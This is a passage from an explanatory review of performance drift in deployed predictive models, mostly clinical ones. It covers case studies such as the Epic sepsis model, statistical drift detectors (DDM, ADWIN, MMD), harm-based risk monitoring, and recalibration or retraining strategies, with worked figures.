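The Perth model improved slightly on its earlier AUC, but it trailed a version that the researchers retrained every six months, which averaged 0.893. Part of this gap may be due to the retrained version's larger training set rather than its more recent data. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows that such a gap can also widen over time, comparing a model trained once in January 2012 with one updated monthly. An owner deciding whether to replace a model needs to compare it with a retrained version, while a doctor deciding whether to keep trusting it probably cares more about how it compares with its own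 past performance.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) used the second comparison in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*. Their data covered more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They chose 242 diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results as outcomes because these were frequent. For each year from 2015 to 2020 with enough data, they compared a model trained on the previous year with one trained on the current year, testing both on current patients. The older model was clearly worse for the population as a whole in only 9.7% of the 1,010 resulting tasks.

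In 93.0% of the tasks, however, the researchers found some group of patients for whom the older model was worse. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because their algorithm searched for such groups and could use the outcome itself to define them. One example is people aged 45 to 50 with a cancer diagnosis, after screening begins at 45 instead of 50. A doctor does not know who belongs to that group at the time of prediction. Even so, average performance can stay stable while predictions get worse for some patients each year.

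### When ranking fails too

A model can lose its ability to rank cases correctly when an organisation changes how it works. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. After the call centre changed its staffing and reorganised its agents' skills, fewer callers hung up, and models trained before the change had AUCs of 0.32 to 0.38. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so these models more often than not gave a caller who hung up a lower score than one who stayed.

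Correcting the probabilities without changing their order could not have fixed these models. Adding data on the centre's operations to the inputs raised the AUC to 0.72 for one type of model and 0.55 for another, but models trained after the first changes did better. These results fit Widmer and Kubat's account of hidden context, since the original inputs did not record how the centre was operating.

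### A new site is a different problem from an older model

A model can also fail because the place where it is used differs from the place where it was trained. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the US health-records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes its first version as a regression with static coefficients, so it was locked in the sense used here.

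*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, reported that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays, well below the developer's figures. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), so the product was less than two years old, though its training data must have been older. The disagreement was partly about how to label sepsis. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

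Later results make the model's age an unlikely explanation. For *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original version in the background at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 at one system to 0.84 at another. The coefficients were identical and roughly the same age everywhere, so most of the 0.19 difference must come from differences between the sites. By comparison, the largest fall over time among Kopanitsa's four systems was 0.07.

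Epic's second version, which each health system tuned on its own past patients, reached 0.82 to 0.92 at the same four health systems. The improvement cannot all be credited to local tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method. Even after tuning, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

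Some of the loss at a new site comes from the mix of patients there and has little to do with the model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models of cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68. Patients in the outside data were more alike, which made them harder to rank by risk.

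Time and place can push the same model's errors in opposite directions. The tooth-loss model overestimated cases in later rounds of its own survey, but underestimated them in a different US survey, where there were 135 cases for every 100 predicted. Lowering its predictions to correct for the model's ageing would have made them worse in the second survey. A hospital can detect a poor match before it switches a model on, by running it on the hospital's own past records. It can detect ageing only by continuing to measure the model's performance, because ageing depends on changes that have not happened yet.

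### Why there is no average rate of decay

We cannot estimate a typical locked model's yearly loss in performance from the published cases, because many were selected for showing decay. For the Wild-Time benchmark, Yao and colleagues explicitly required a substantial drop in performance before they would include a dataset. They left out a rainfall dataset because accuracy hardly fell, from 47.6% when training and test data came from mixed dates to 46.1% on later months. They also left out a drug-binding dataset, where performance fell by half, because the drop was too sudden. The benchmark's average therefore measures decay in a collection of datasets chosen for gradual decay.

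Selection can also hide losses. Kopanitsa excluded retrained systems and those whose thresholds had changed, which may well include the ones that failed worst. An average over models still running two years later would also leave out any that hospitals had switched off. Ji and colleagues mention one such model, a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan Hospital that had to be deactivated after it began to give spurious warnings in April 2020, when the pandemic changed who was in hospital.

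A low rate of decay is not always a good sign, either, because a model that performs poorly to begin with has less to lose. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares ways of training clinical models at two US health systems. One method, which prepares for the worst case, had the slowest decline, losing only 1.8% over eight years, but it also had the lowest worst-case AUC, at 0.73. A model trained only on the most recent year lost 11.5% within two years at one of the health systems.

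A locked model's performance can also drop suddenly, in a way that an average rate of decline doesn't describe. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening AI that had not changed. A software update to the mammography equipment altered the images slightly, and the share of women recalled for further tests tripled. A yearly rate of decline would have been useless to that clinic before or after the update.

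The scan of insurance claims comes closest to a fair sample, because Ji and colleagues chose outcomes by how common they were, not by whether they had changed. Still, its 9.7% figure is for a one-year gap in one region, with models built from billing records. Vela and colleagues' 91% covers longer gaps and counts degradation of any size. The two figures measure different things, so averaging them would not give a better estimate of how long a particular model will last.

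## How can drift be detected, and what stays invisible?

There is no general rate of decay, so the owner of a locked model has to measure that model's performance. A drift detector automates part of this work. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) explain in *The Window Dilemma* that most detectors compare two windows, or stretches of data from different periods, and raise an alarm if they differ enough. Some detectors compare the model's errors, so they need labels. Others compare only the inputs or the model's outputs, which are available immediately but are weaker evidence of whether the model is still right.

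### Watching the error rate

One of the simplest detectors is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It keeps a running count of the model's errors as labels arrive. After i labels, let p_i be the share of predictions that were wrong, and let s_i be the standard deviation of that share, which measures how far it typically strays by chance:

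s_i = √(p_i × (1 − p_i) / i)

DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It gives a warning when

p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

and declares drift when

p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

If the error rate falls again after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm. If the rate instead reaches the drift level, the method trains a new model on the examples that arrived since the warning.

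Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 cases, which makes s_min about 0.95 percentage points. The warning level is then 11.9% and the drift level 12.8%. If the true error rate jumps to 30%, DDM will typically warn after about 50 more labels and declare drift after about 100. If the model had already handled 10,000 cases with a 10% error rate, DDM would need about 310 labels to declare drift. This is because p_i is an average over the model's whole record, so recent errors change it slowly after a long good record.

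Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial streams, where they knew when the concept changed. On a stream with abrupt changes, a neural network's final error rate was 35% without DDM and 0.2% with it. On a stream with gradual changes, DDM reduced the error rate only from 23.3% to 22.5%. They also ran the method on census data from a single date, where the concept should be stable, and it never signalled drift.

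ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, spares the user from guessing how long the window should be. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep a long window while the data are stable and shorten the window when they change. For a deployed model, the window can hold its last n error scores, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. ADWIN tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ scores and a newer part with n₁. It reports a change and drops old data if the two error rates differ by at least

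ε = √((1/2m) × ln(4/δ′)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and δ′ = δ/n

The user chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm at any one check. Dividing δ by n accounts for the many places where the window could be cut. Menelaus, an open-source library of drift detectors, sets δ to 0.002 by default and runs the check once every 32 labels.

With 500 labels in each part, 1/m is 0.004 and δ′ is 0.000002. The logarithm of 4/δ′ is about 14.5, so ε is √(0.002 × 14.5), or 0.17. A model's error rate would have to rise from 10% to 27% before ADWIN detected a change. With 5,000 labels in each part, a rise of about 6 percentage points is enough.

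This rule is cautious because it has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, however much they vary. A model that is usually right has error scores that vary little. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore also give a version that uses σ², the variance of the scores in the window:

ε = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/3m) × ln(2/δ′)

Menelaus uses this version unless the user asks for the conservative one. The default version relies on the averages being approximately normally distributed, so its limit on false alarms is also approximate. The table gives the rise in the error rate, in percentage points, that each version needs to detect drift when δ is 0.002.

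| Labels in each half | Basic rule | Variance-based rule, error rate starts at 10% | Variance-based rule, error rate starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 12.9 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The variance-based version helps most when the model is accurate and labels are plentiful, so a hospital that confirms only a few hundred diagnoses a year gains little from it.

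Slow drift is harder to detect than these figures suggest. If the error rate climbs in a straight line by 8 points across the window, the averages of the older and newer parts differ by only 4 points, wherever ADWIN makes the cut. With 10,000 labels in the window and a starting error rate of 10%, this difference is just below the variance-based threshold. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, also found that ADWIN largely failed to respond to gradual drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that a short window reacts quickly to sudden changes, while a long one gives the stable averages needed to find slow ones.

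Another approach compares two models. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes the "paired learners" of Bach and Maloof, in which one model learns from all past data and the other only from a recent stretch. The method signals drift if the recent model is too often right where the other is wrong. A locked model could replace the one trained on all past data. The comparison would then estimate R_t(f) − R_t(g), the gap between the locked model and a current alternative.

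When the error rate rises, the owner still has to find out why. Rotalinti and colleagues, an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, list drops in accuracy, sensitivity and AUC as possible signs of concept drift, but note that a change in the inputs or in prevalence can also cause them. Comparing error rates for each type of case helps. If the car detector from the first section has the same error rates as before on clear and on snowy pictures, more snow explains its higher overall error rate. If its error rate on clear pictures has risen, the weather doesn't explain that rise.

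### Watching the inputs

Detectors that work without labels usually follow the set-up in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025). The owner compares a reference window of older, labelled cases with a detection window of new, unlabelled ones to test whether the inputs in both come from the same distribution.

For a single numerical input, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of values that are no greater than x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new versions of this curve:

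D = max_x |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 40% of the earlier patients and 55% of the later ones were aged 50 or under, D is at least 0.15. With 1,000 patients in each window, a D of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

Testing each input separately can miss a change in how inputs combine. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of age and obesity, whose correlation may shift as lifestyles change. The proportions of old patients and obese patients could both stay the same while obesity became less common among the old and more common among the young.

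Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead. It uses a function k that gives pairs of similar records a high score and pairs of dissimilar ones a low score. With x and x′ standing for two random old records, and z and z′ for two random new ones,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(x, z)]

If the distribution has not changed, an old record resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the three terms cancel out. If it has changed, records from the same window are on average more similar than records from different windows. How quickly the test detects a particular change depends on k.

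A third method trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The owner labels the old records 0 and the new ones 1, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its AUC on the rest. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier separates old from new no better than chance. The Perth emergency department's classifier had an AUC of 0.70, which indicates a clear difference. The owner can also learn what has changed by checking which inputs the classifier relied on. The result depends on the type of classifier, so Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two versions of one such detector, D3.

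All these methods test whether the inputs are statistically independent of time. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank company shares, cites a proof by Hinder and colleagues that universal detectors exist for this task under broad conditions. Given enough data, such a detector will find any kind of change in P(X).

Such sensitivity is a drawback if most changes are harmless. Dasari compared the earlier and later parts of a public fraud-detection dataset of 590,000 transactions. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests found significant changes in 190 of the 428 inputs at the 0.1% level, where chance alone would produce fewer than one. Yet the fraud model did not consistently get worse. At that level, two samples of 295,000 differ significantly if the widest gap between their cumulative distributions is about half a percentage point, so a significant result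 in a large sample may reflect a very small change.

One remedy is to watch only for changes that affect the model's predictions. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* does this by tracking how many inputs fall in the region where the classifier is unsure. *STUDD* (2021) trains a second model, the student, to copy the deployed model's predictions. If the two start to disagree more often, the inputs have probably moved into a region where the student had few examples to learn from. When the change is large, counting the model's outputs can be enough. In the breast-screening case from the previous section, the clinic could see the jump in recalls without knowing who had cancer.

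### Changes that leave no trace

Suppose 90% of patients with the same record, X = a, have a certain disease. The model predicts the disease for all of them and is right nine times out of ten. Then a vaccine that is not in the record reduces the share to 10%, while as many patients with this record come to the hospital as before. P(Y=1|X=a) has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, and P(X) has not changed. The locked model is now wrong about nine in ten of these patients. If they make up 5% of all patients, the overall error rate has risen by 4 percentage points.

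No test on the inputs can detect this change. A test is a rule that takes n inputs and either raises an alarm or does not, so how often it raises one depends only on the distribution of those inputs. For any such rule,

P_after(alarm) − P_before(alarm) ≤ TV

Here TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the n inputs before and after the change. If the distributions are identical, TV is zero, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm only 5% of the time after the change. Collecting more inputs does not raise that rate.

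The same holds for anything the owner computes from the inputs, including the model's probabilities, its measures of uncertainty and its disagreement with a student model. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proves that if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no combination of predicted error scores beats chance at detecting the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that when its simulations changed only P(Y|X), every label-free measure moved by exactly zero in every window, in both fields tested. The mathematics guarantees that result, so the experiment mainly checks that the software works as intended.

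Real changes often affect both the inputs and their relationship to the outcome. A new treatment, for example, may attract different patients as well as change their outcomes. An input test can then raise an alarm because the patients are different, although the harm comes from the change in outcomes. The same paper cites a benchmark study by Lukats and colleagues, in which fully unsupervised detectors found changes in P(Y|X) only when the inputs shifted too. An owner who relies on input tests can therefore miss a change in P(Y|X) that leaves the inputs as they were.

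Detectors can miss important changes even when labels are available. DDM and ADWIN would have missed the fall in prevalence in the first section's worked example, because the test's overall error rate stayed the same while far fewer of its alarms were correct. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) concludes that detectors based on a model's loss are in general unsuitable for monitoring whether the environment has changed. This objection is less serious for an owner who wants to know whether the model still works, provided that the loss reflects what users care about. The hospital could have run a separate detector on the share of alarms that were correct.

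### Waiting for labels

An alarm based on the model's errors cannot go off until labels arrive. *STUDD* notes that labels may arrive late, cover only some cases or never arrive. The time to an alarm is the label delay plus the time needed to collect enough labels to detect the drift.

A hypothetical model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It scores 40 patients a day, and its ADWIN window holds 5,000 labels from before a change. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, ADWIN's basic rule needs about 210 new labels to detect the change, or just over five days' worth. The first of these labels takes 30 days to arrive, so the alarm comes after about 35 days. By then the model has scored 1,400 patients and made about 280 more errors than it would have made at the old error rate.

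If the error rate rises only to 15%, ADWIN needs about 11,200 new labels, which take more than nine months to collect. Getting each label sooner would help very little in this case, because the main limit is the number of patients, but it would help greatly in the first case. For a model that predicts diabetes within five years, the wait for labels is by far the biggest obstacle, so the owner needs an earlier sign, such as a blood sugar measurement after one year.

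Missing labels can also make a measured error rate misleading. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't directly measure its model's error rate on the applicants it turned down.

When labels are expensive, an owner can reserve them for confirming suspected drift. The two-stage detector in *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) first looks for signs of change without labels, and requests labels only if it finds such signs. This reduces false alarms, which label-free detectors are prone to because they have trouble telling noise from real change. However, the first stage cannot detect a change confined to P(Y|X), so the detector never requests the labels that could reveal it.

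*Time to Retrain?* (2024) presents CDSeer, a detector that uses labels for a subset of cases, partly because unsupervised detectors miss concept drift when the inputs stay the same. Even a simple version of this idea, in which experts label a few randomly chosen cases every day, would eventually reveal the change in the vaccine example, but slowly, because only one in 20 of those cases would come from the affected group.

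### The cost of frequent checks

If a hospital runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week on fresh data, it should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one is 93%. Each alarm takes time to investigate and may lead the hospital to replace the model unnecessarily. After several, staff may start to ignore them.

Repeatedly checking a growing dataset creates a similar problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated streams of zeros and ones with a true average of 0.6 and computed a standard lower confidence bound, which should exceed the true average at most 10% of the time. The bound met that limit when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they updated it as data arrived, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least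 once quickly passed 10%.

A statistician can correct for this by dividing the permitted error among all the checks. For example, the i-th check may use a false-alarm rate of 6δ/(π²i²), because these rates sum to δ over infinitely many checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this restores the guarantee but makes the test much less sensitive. The correction treats each check as a separate chance of error, although successive checks use almost the same data.

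Tuning the detector is also difficult. On Dasari's artificial data, ADWIN raised no false alarms before the drift with δ at 0.002, but at 0.001 it sometimes missed an abrupt change completely. On the fraud data, where only 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, it used all its allowed retraining runs on false alarms before the drift in 51 of 54 settings. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which made the stream of errors erratic. Clustered errors may also have contributed, since ADWIN's guarantee assumes that cases are independent.

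Model owners also rarely learn whether a drift alarm was right, because nobody has a record of when the real concept changed. This is one reason Gower-Winter and colleagues call drift detection ill-posed. Their argument matters most when owners use alarms to decide when to retrain.

### Testing only for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose to raise an alarm only when the model's risk has increased by more than the owner is willing to accept. Let R₀ be the risk under the original conditions and τ the tolerated increase. Because the distribution may keep changing, they track the running risk, the average of the true risks for all cases up to time t:

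R̄_t = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) / t

The owner knows neither risk exactly, so the test uses a confidence bound for each. From the validation data it computes U, which is probably higher than R₀. From the labels that arrive in use it computes L_t, which is probably lower than R̄_t. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + τ

The method constructs L_t as part of a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, so the owner can check after every label and stop at any time. If the running risk never exceeds R₀ + τ, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ.

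In one simulation with 1,000 validation cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained a U, the upper bound on the validation risk, about 2.5 points above the measured risk. With a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, a similar test would raise an alarm only once L_t, the lower bound on the risk in deployment, passed 17.5%. Because of the guarantee on false alarms, the owner waits longer for an alarm than with a test that compares two averages.

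The guarantee requires labels, which may arrive late or in batches, and a loss with a fixed maximum. It assumes that the cases are independent but not that the drift takes a particular form, so it can be used more widely than methods that assume pure covariate shift or a pure change in prevalence. In medicine, as Podkopaev and Ramdas note, an epidemic may change how common a disease is while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms.

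Their experiments show why it is useful to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Only one distortion, shifting the digits within the frame, consistently did serious damage to the network's performance, although it looks the mildest to a person. Performance stayed within the tolerance when the digits were blurred or had a zigzag drawn over them. A test for changes in the inputs would have raised an alarm for all three distortions, given enough images.

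Testing for any change in the data can fail to distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift, even when labels are available. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow drifts in which one class became more common, but only one drift harmed the model. They applied a method that tests whether the data still come from a single distribution. It behaved similarly in both cases, even though they had designed its scores to reflect the model's errors.

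The running risk responds slowly to change because it gives the first case as much weight as the latest. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the running average takes more than 3,300 further cases to pass 15%, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. After only 1,000 cases at 10%, it would take about 330. A model with a long good record could therefore do harm for a long time before the test raised an alarm.

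Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually happen, but on average only after at least 1/δ cases, or 1,000 if δ is 0.001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), by Shekhar and Ramdas, develops another method for detecting when a change happened and applies it to harmful shifts. The more the model's risk has risen, the shorter the method's expected delay in detecting the change.

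### Harm tests with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, extend the method to deployed models that never receive true labels. They train a second model on older, labelled data to estimate the size of the first model's error on each input. They then choose a threshold that separates likely large errors from small ones and track the share of new cases whose estimated error is above it. The second model only has to separate these two groups roughly, which is easier than predicting the exact size of each error.

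Their limit on false alarms depends on one main assumption. The share of cases that the second model flags but the first model handles well must not, on average over time, exceed its level in the original data. The assumption would fail if the hospital began receiving many patients who look difficult but turn out to be easy, and the owner cannot check for this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they report only small violations in realistic tests.

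A test on real changes used a separate income model for each US state, trained on 2014 census data and applied to other states and years. The detector caught 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error caught 1% of the harmful shifts. Because the tolerance was zero, even shifts that raised the error only slightly counted as harmful, so the 48% probably understates how well the method finds serious harm. Still, an absence of alarms from such a detector is weak evidence that the model is safe. For the patients with record a, it would be no evidence, because the second model's estimates depend only on the inputs.

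Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many artificial ones. A second model supplies a label for every new case, and experts label a small sample. The risk estimate, in its simplest form, is

estimated risk = average loss on unlabelled cases, using artificial labels + average of (true loss − loss using artificial labels) on the expert-labelled cases

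Suppose the artificial labels imply that the deployed model errs on 12% of the unlabelled cases. On the expert-labelled sample, they imply an error rate of 11%, but the true rate is 15%. Adding this 4-point difference to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the artificial labels are poor, though better labels make it more precise. The full method also adjusts the weight given to the artificial labels, using only earlier data.

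In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to a classifier's input images. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm. In a test on a language model that answered questions, harmful conditions started at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the monitor that used only true labels.

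The artificial labels therefore saved some time, but most of the delay remained. Unless they stated otherwise, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that wanted a much lower chance would have to wait longer or collect more labels.

The method of Zhang and colleagues makes no assumption about the quality of the second model. They contrast this with purely unsupervised monitors, whose guarantees depend on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that owners find hard to check. Relying on calibration is particularly risky for a locked model because calibration is often the first property to deteriorate.

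Their method needs the expert-labelled cases to come from the same distribution as the rest. The owner can easily arrange this by picking cases at random for experts to label, but it is harder when labels come from routine care. If doctors order the confirming test mainly for patients who already look ill, a correction estimated from those patients may be wrong for everyone else.

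## How should a model be adapted, and when is retraining worth it?

If an owner confirms that a locked model's risk has risen, they can change two numbers in the model, replace it entirely, or do something in between. Larger changes can correct more faults, but they need more new labels and make more of the original test evidence obsolete. All these methods are compatible with locking, as long as somebody tests each new version before release.

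### Recalibration and partial refitting

A regression model multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum into a probability. The simplest recalibration changes only the intercept. The two-number correction described earlier also changes the slope, which controls how spread out the predicted risks are. Revision re-estimates individual coefficients, and extension adds new inputs. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of cancer tests that use blood and other body fluids, advises recalibration when a model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are systematically off. It recommends revision when the inputs relate to the outcome in a substantially different way.

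*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied these repairs to a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The researchers were moving the model to Chinese patients, so the mismatch came from the new site rather than the model's age, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases. The table gives some of the coefficients.

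| Version | Age, per year | Open-chest surgery | Chronic kidney disease | Intercept | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.026 | 0.497 | 0.152 | −2.465 | 0.694 |
| New intercept | 0.026 | 0.497 | 0.152 | −3.119 | 0.695 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.204 | −3.412 | 0.695 |
| All re-estimated | 0.017 | −0.917 | 1.543 | −1.914 | 0.703 |

The new intercept cuts every patient's predicted odds of complications to about 52% of their former value, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes 18%. Changing the slope as well multiplies every coefficient by about 1.34. Neither change affects the ranking of patients, so the rise in AUC from 0.694 to 0.695 is presumably due to rounding.

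Re-estimating everything raised the AUC only to 0.703, well within the margin of error. But it reversed the estimated effect of open-chest surgery, from a 64% increase in the odds of complications to a 60% decrease. The reversal may reflect a real difference between the two groups of patients, but refitting on limited data can also produce such results by chance.

Light repairs also brought most of the benefit in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, which updated a model that predicts the outcome of early pregnancies doctors cannot yet locate. On later patients, the unchanged model had a Brier score of 0.172. This score is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. New intercepts lowered it to 0.165, new slopes to 0.158, and a refit of all coefficients to 0.157. Letting the effects of the inputs follow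 new curves lowered it to 0.153, and adding a measurement of the hormone progesterone to 0.150.

A series of statistical tests for choosing between such repairs still selected the refit over recalibration. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, however, reports that for repeatedly updated models, neither this testing procedure nor routine refitting ever did better than recalibration, and both often needed substantially more data to do as well. The amount of new data probably explains much of the difference between these results.

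In the same comparison, every updating strategy beat leaving the model alone, but updating may not help when nothing has changed. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models were less well calibrated than an untouched one when the event rate stayed constant, presumably because each update fitted some noise. When the rate rose or fell over time, the untouched model's intercept moved further from the correct value at every prediction time.

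### Incremental updates

An incremental update changes the parameters slightly after each new labelled example or batch. The usual rule is

θ_new = θ_old − η × g

Here θ stands for the parameters, g is the direction in which the loss on the new data rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A large η makes the model adapt quickly to changes but also fit noise. The owner doesn't need an archive of old data or a separate training run, but each update produces a slightly different model that nobody has tested.

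Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, examined whether a forecasting model needs to update at every step. Forecasting suits incremental learning because the correct answer arrives by itself once the forecast date has passed. Their method adds up recent surprises and lets old ones fade:

u_t = λ × u_{t−1} + s_t

s_t measures how surprising the latest error is and should average about zero if nothing has changed. The model updates only when u_t reaches a threshold. With λ at 0.9 and a threshold of 5, a single surprise of size 1 fades to 0.35 after ten steps and never triggers an update, but a surprise of that size at every step triggers an update after seven steps.

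On seven artificial streams with built-in drift, this method made about half as many updates as a method that updated at every step, and achieved 98.9% of that method's improvement over a frozen model. On eight real series, such as electricity use and road traffic, adapting made almost no difference. Soriano and colleagues found the strongest real drift in exchange rates, but even there the frozen and selectively updated models had the same average error, 0.761, while constant updating gave 0.766. Drift therefore makes an update worthwhile only if recent errors also help to predict the next ones.

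### Windows and forgetting factors

Heavier methods refit the model to a chosen stretch of past data. With a sliding window, the owner trains on the latest r examples and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. A forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, phases out old examples gradually by giving each one the weight γ^k once k newer ones have arrived. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 1,000 when γ is 0.999. At that setting, an example 1,000 steps old has about 37% of the newest one's weight.

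A short window leaves the model with too few examples, while a long one includes examples from a world that has since changed. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the standard bound on the resulting error, which is proportional to

√(d/r) + Δ × r

Here d measures the complexity of the model family, and Δ is the most the distribution can change from one example to the next. The first term is the statistical error, which falls as the window grows, and the second is the drift error, which rises. This version ignores constant factors, so it shows how the best window changes with d and Δ but does not give a usable sample size.

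At the best r, the slope of the sum is zero:

−½ × √d × r^(−3/2) + Δ = 0

Solving for r gives

r* = (d / (4Δ²))^(1/3)

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 examples, and it grows to about 2,900 if the drift is ten times slower.

| Complexity d | Drift per example Δ | Best window r* | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
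| 10 | 0.00001 | 2,924 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 368 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 2,924 | 0.585 | 0.292 | 0.877 |

Collecting more data cannot bring the sum below the value in the last column, because older examples add more drift error than they remove in statistical error. This limit is highest for complex models. With d at 1,000, the bound is close to useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway. The effect of complexity helps explain why recalibration, which estimates only two numbers, can work with so little new data. The comparison somewhat overstates recalibration's advantage, because the formula omits any ranking errors carried over from the old model.

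The window only needs to be roughly right. In the first row, halving the best window raises the sum by about 11%, and doubling it raises the sum by about 14%. A window ten times too long raises the sum to 0.67, more than three times the minimum.

The bound assumes that drift may continue steadily in one direction. After an abrupt change, the best window usually contains all the data since the change, once enough examples have arrived. With recurring drift, data from last winter may be more useful this winter than data from last month, but a single sliding window can't favour the older data.

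Owners rarely know Δ, and Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does not need it. It starts with the latest example and repeatedly doubles the window. Before each doubling, it compares every function's average over the latest r examples with its average over the latest 2r, and finds the largest gap in the family. If the gap is small, the older examples add little error from drift, so the window grows. If the gap is too large to be chance, the distribution must have changed, and the algorithm stops at r. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the error is within a constant factor of the best bound any window could give. The proof uses large constants and assumes independent examples, and for some families of models the largest gap is hard to compute.

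### Ensembles and full retraining

An ensemble combines the predictions of many models, so it can replace weak members and keep the rest. In an adaptive random forest, the members are decision trees, and drift detectors help decide which trees to replace. A false alarm may then lead to replacing one tree instead of the whole model. Full retraining discards the old model and fits a new one to a recent window of data or to all the data collected so far.

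Replacing trees after an alarm makes sense only if alarms mark real changes. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that perceived drift depends partly on the chosen window, which they call the window dilemma. In their example, a measurement's average rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that splits the data in the middle compares two halves with averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, and neither half describes the start or the present. A split near the end describes the present well but mixes almost all the earlier data into a distribution that never existed at any one time. The owner would already have to know how the data had changed to choose the best split.

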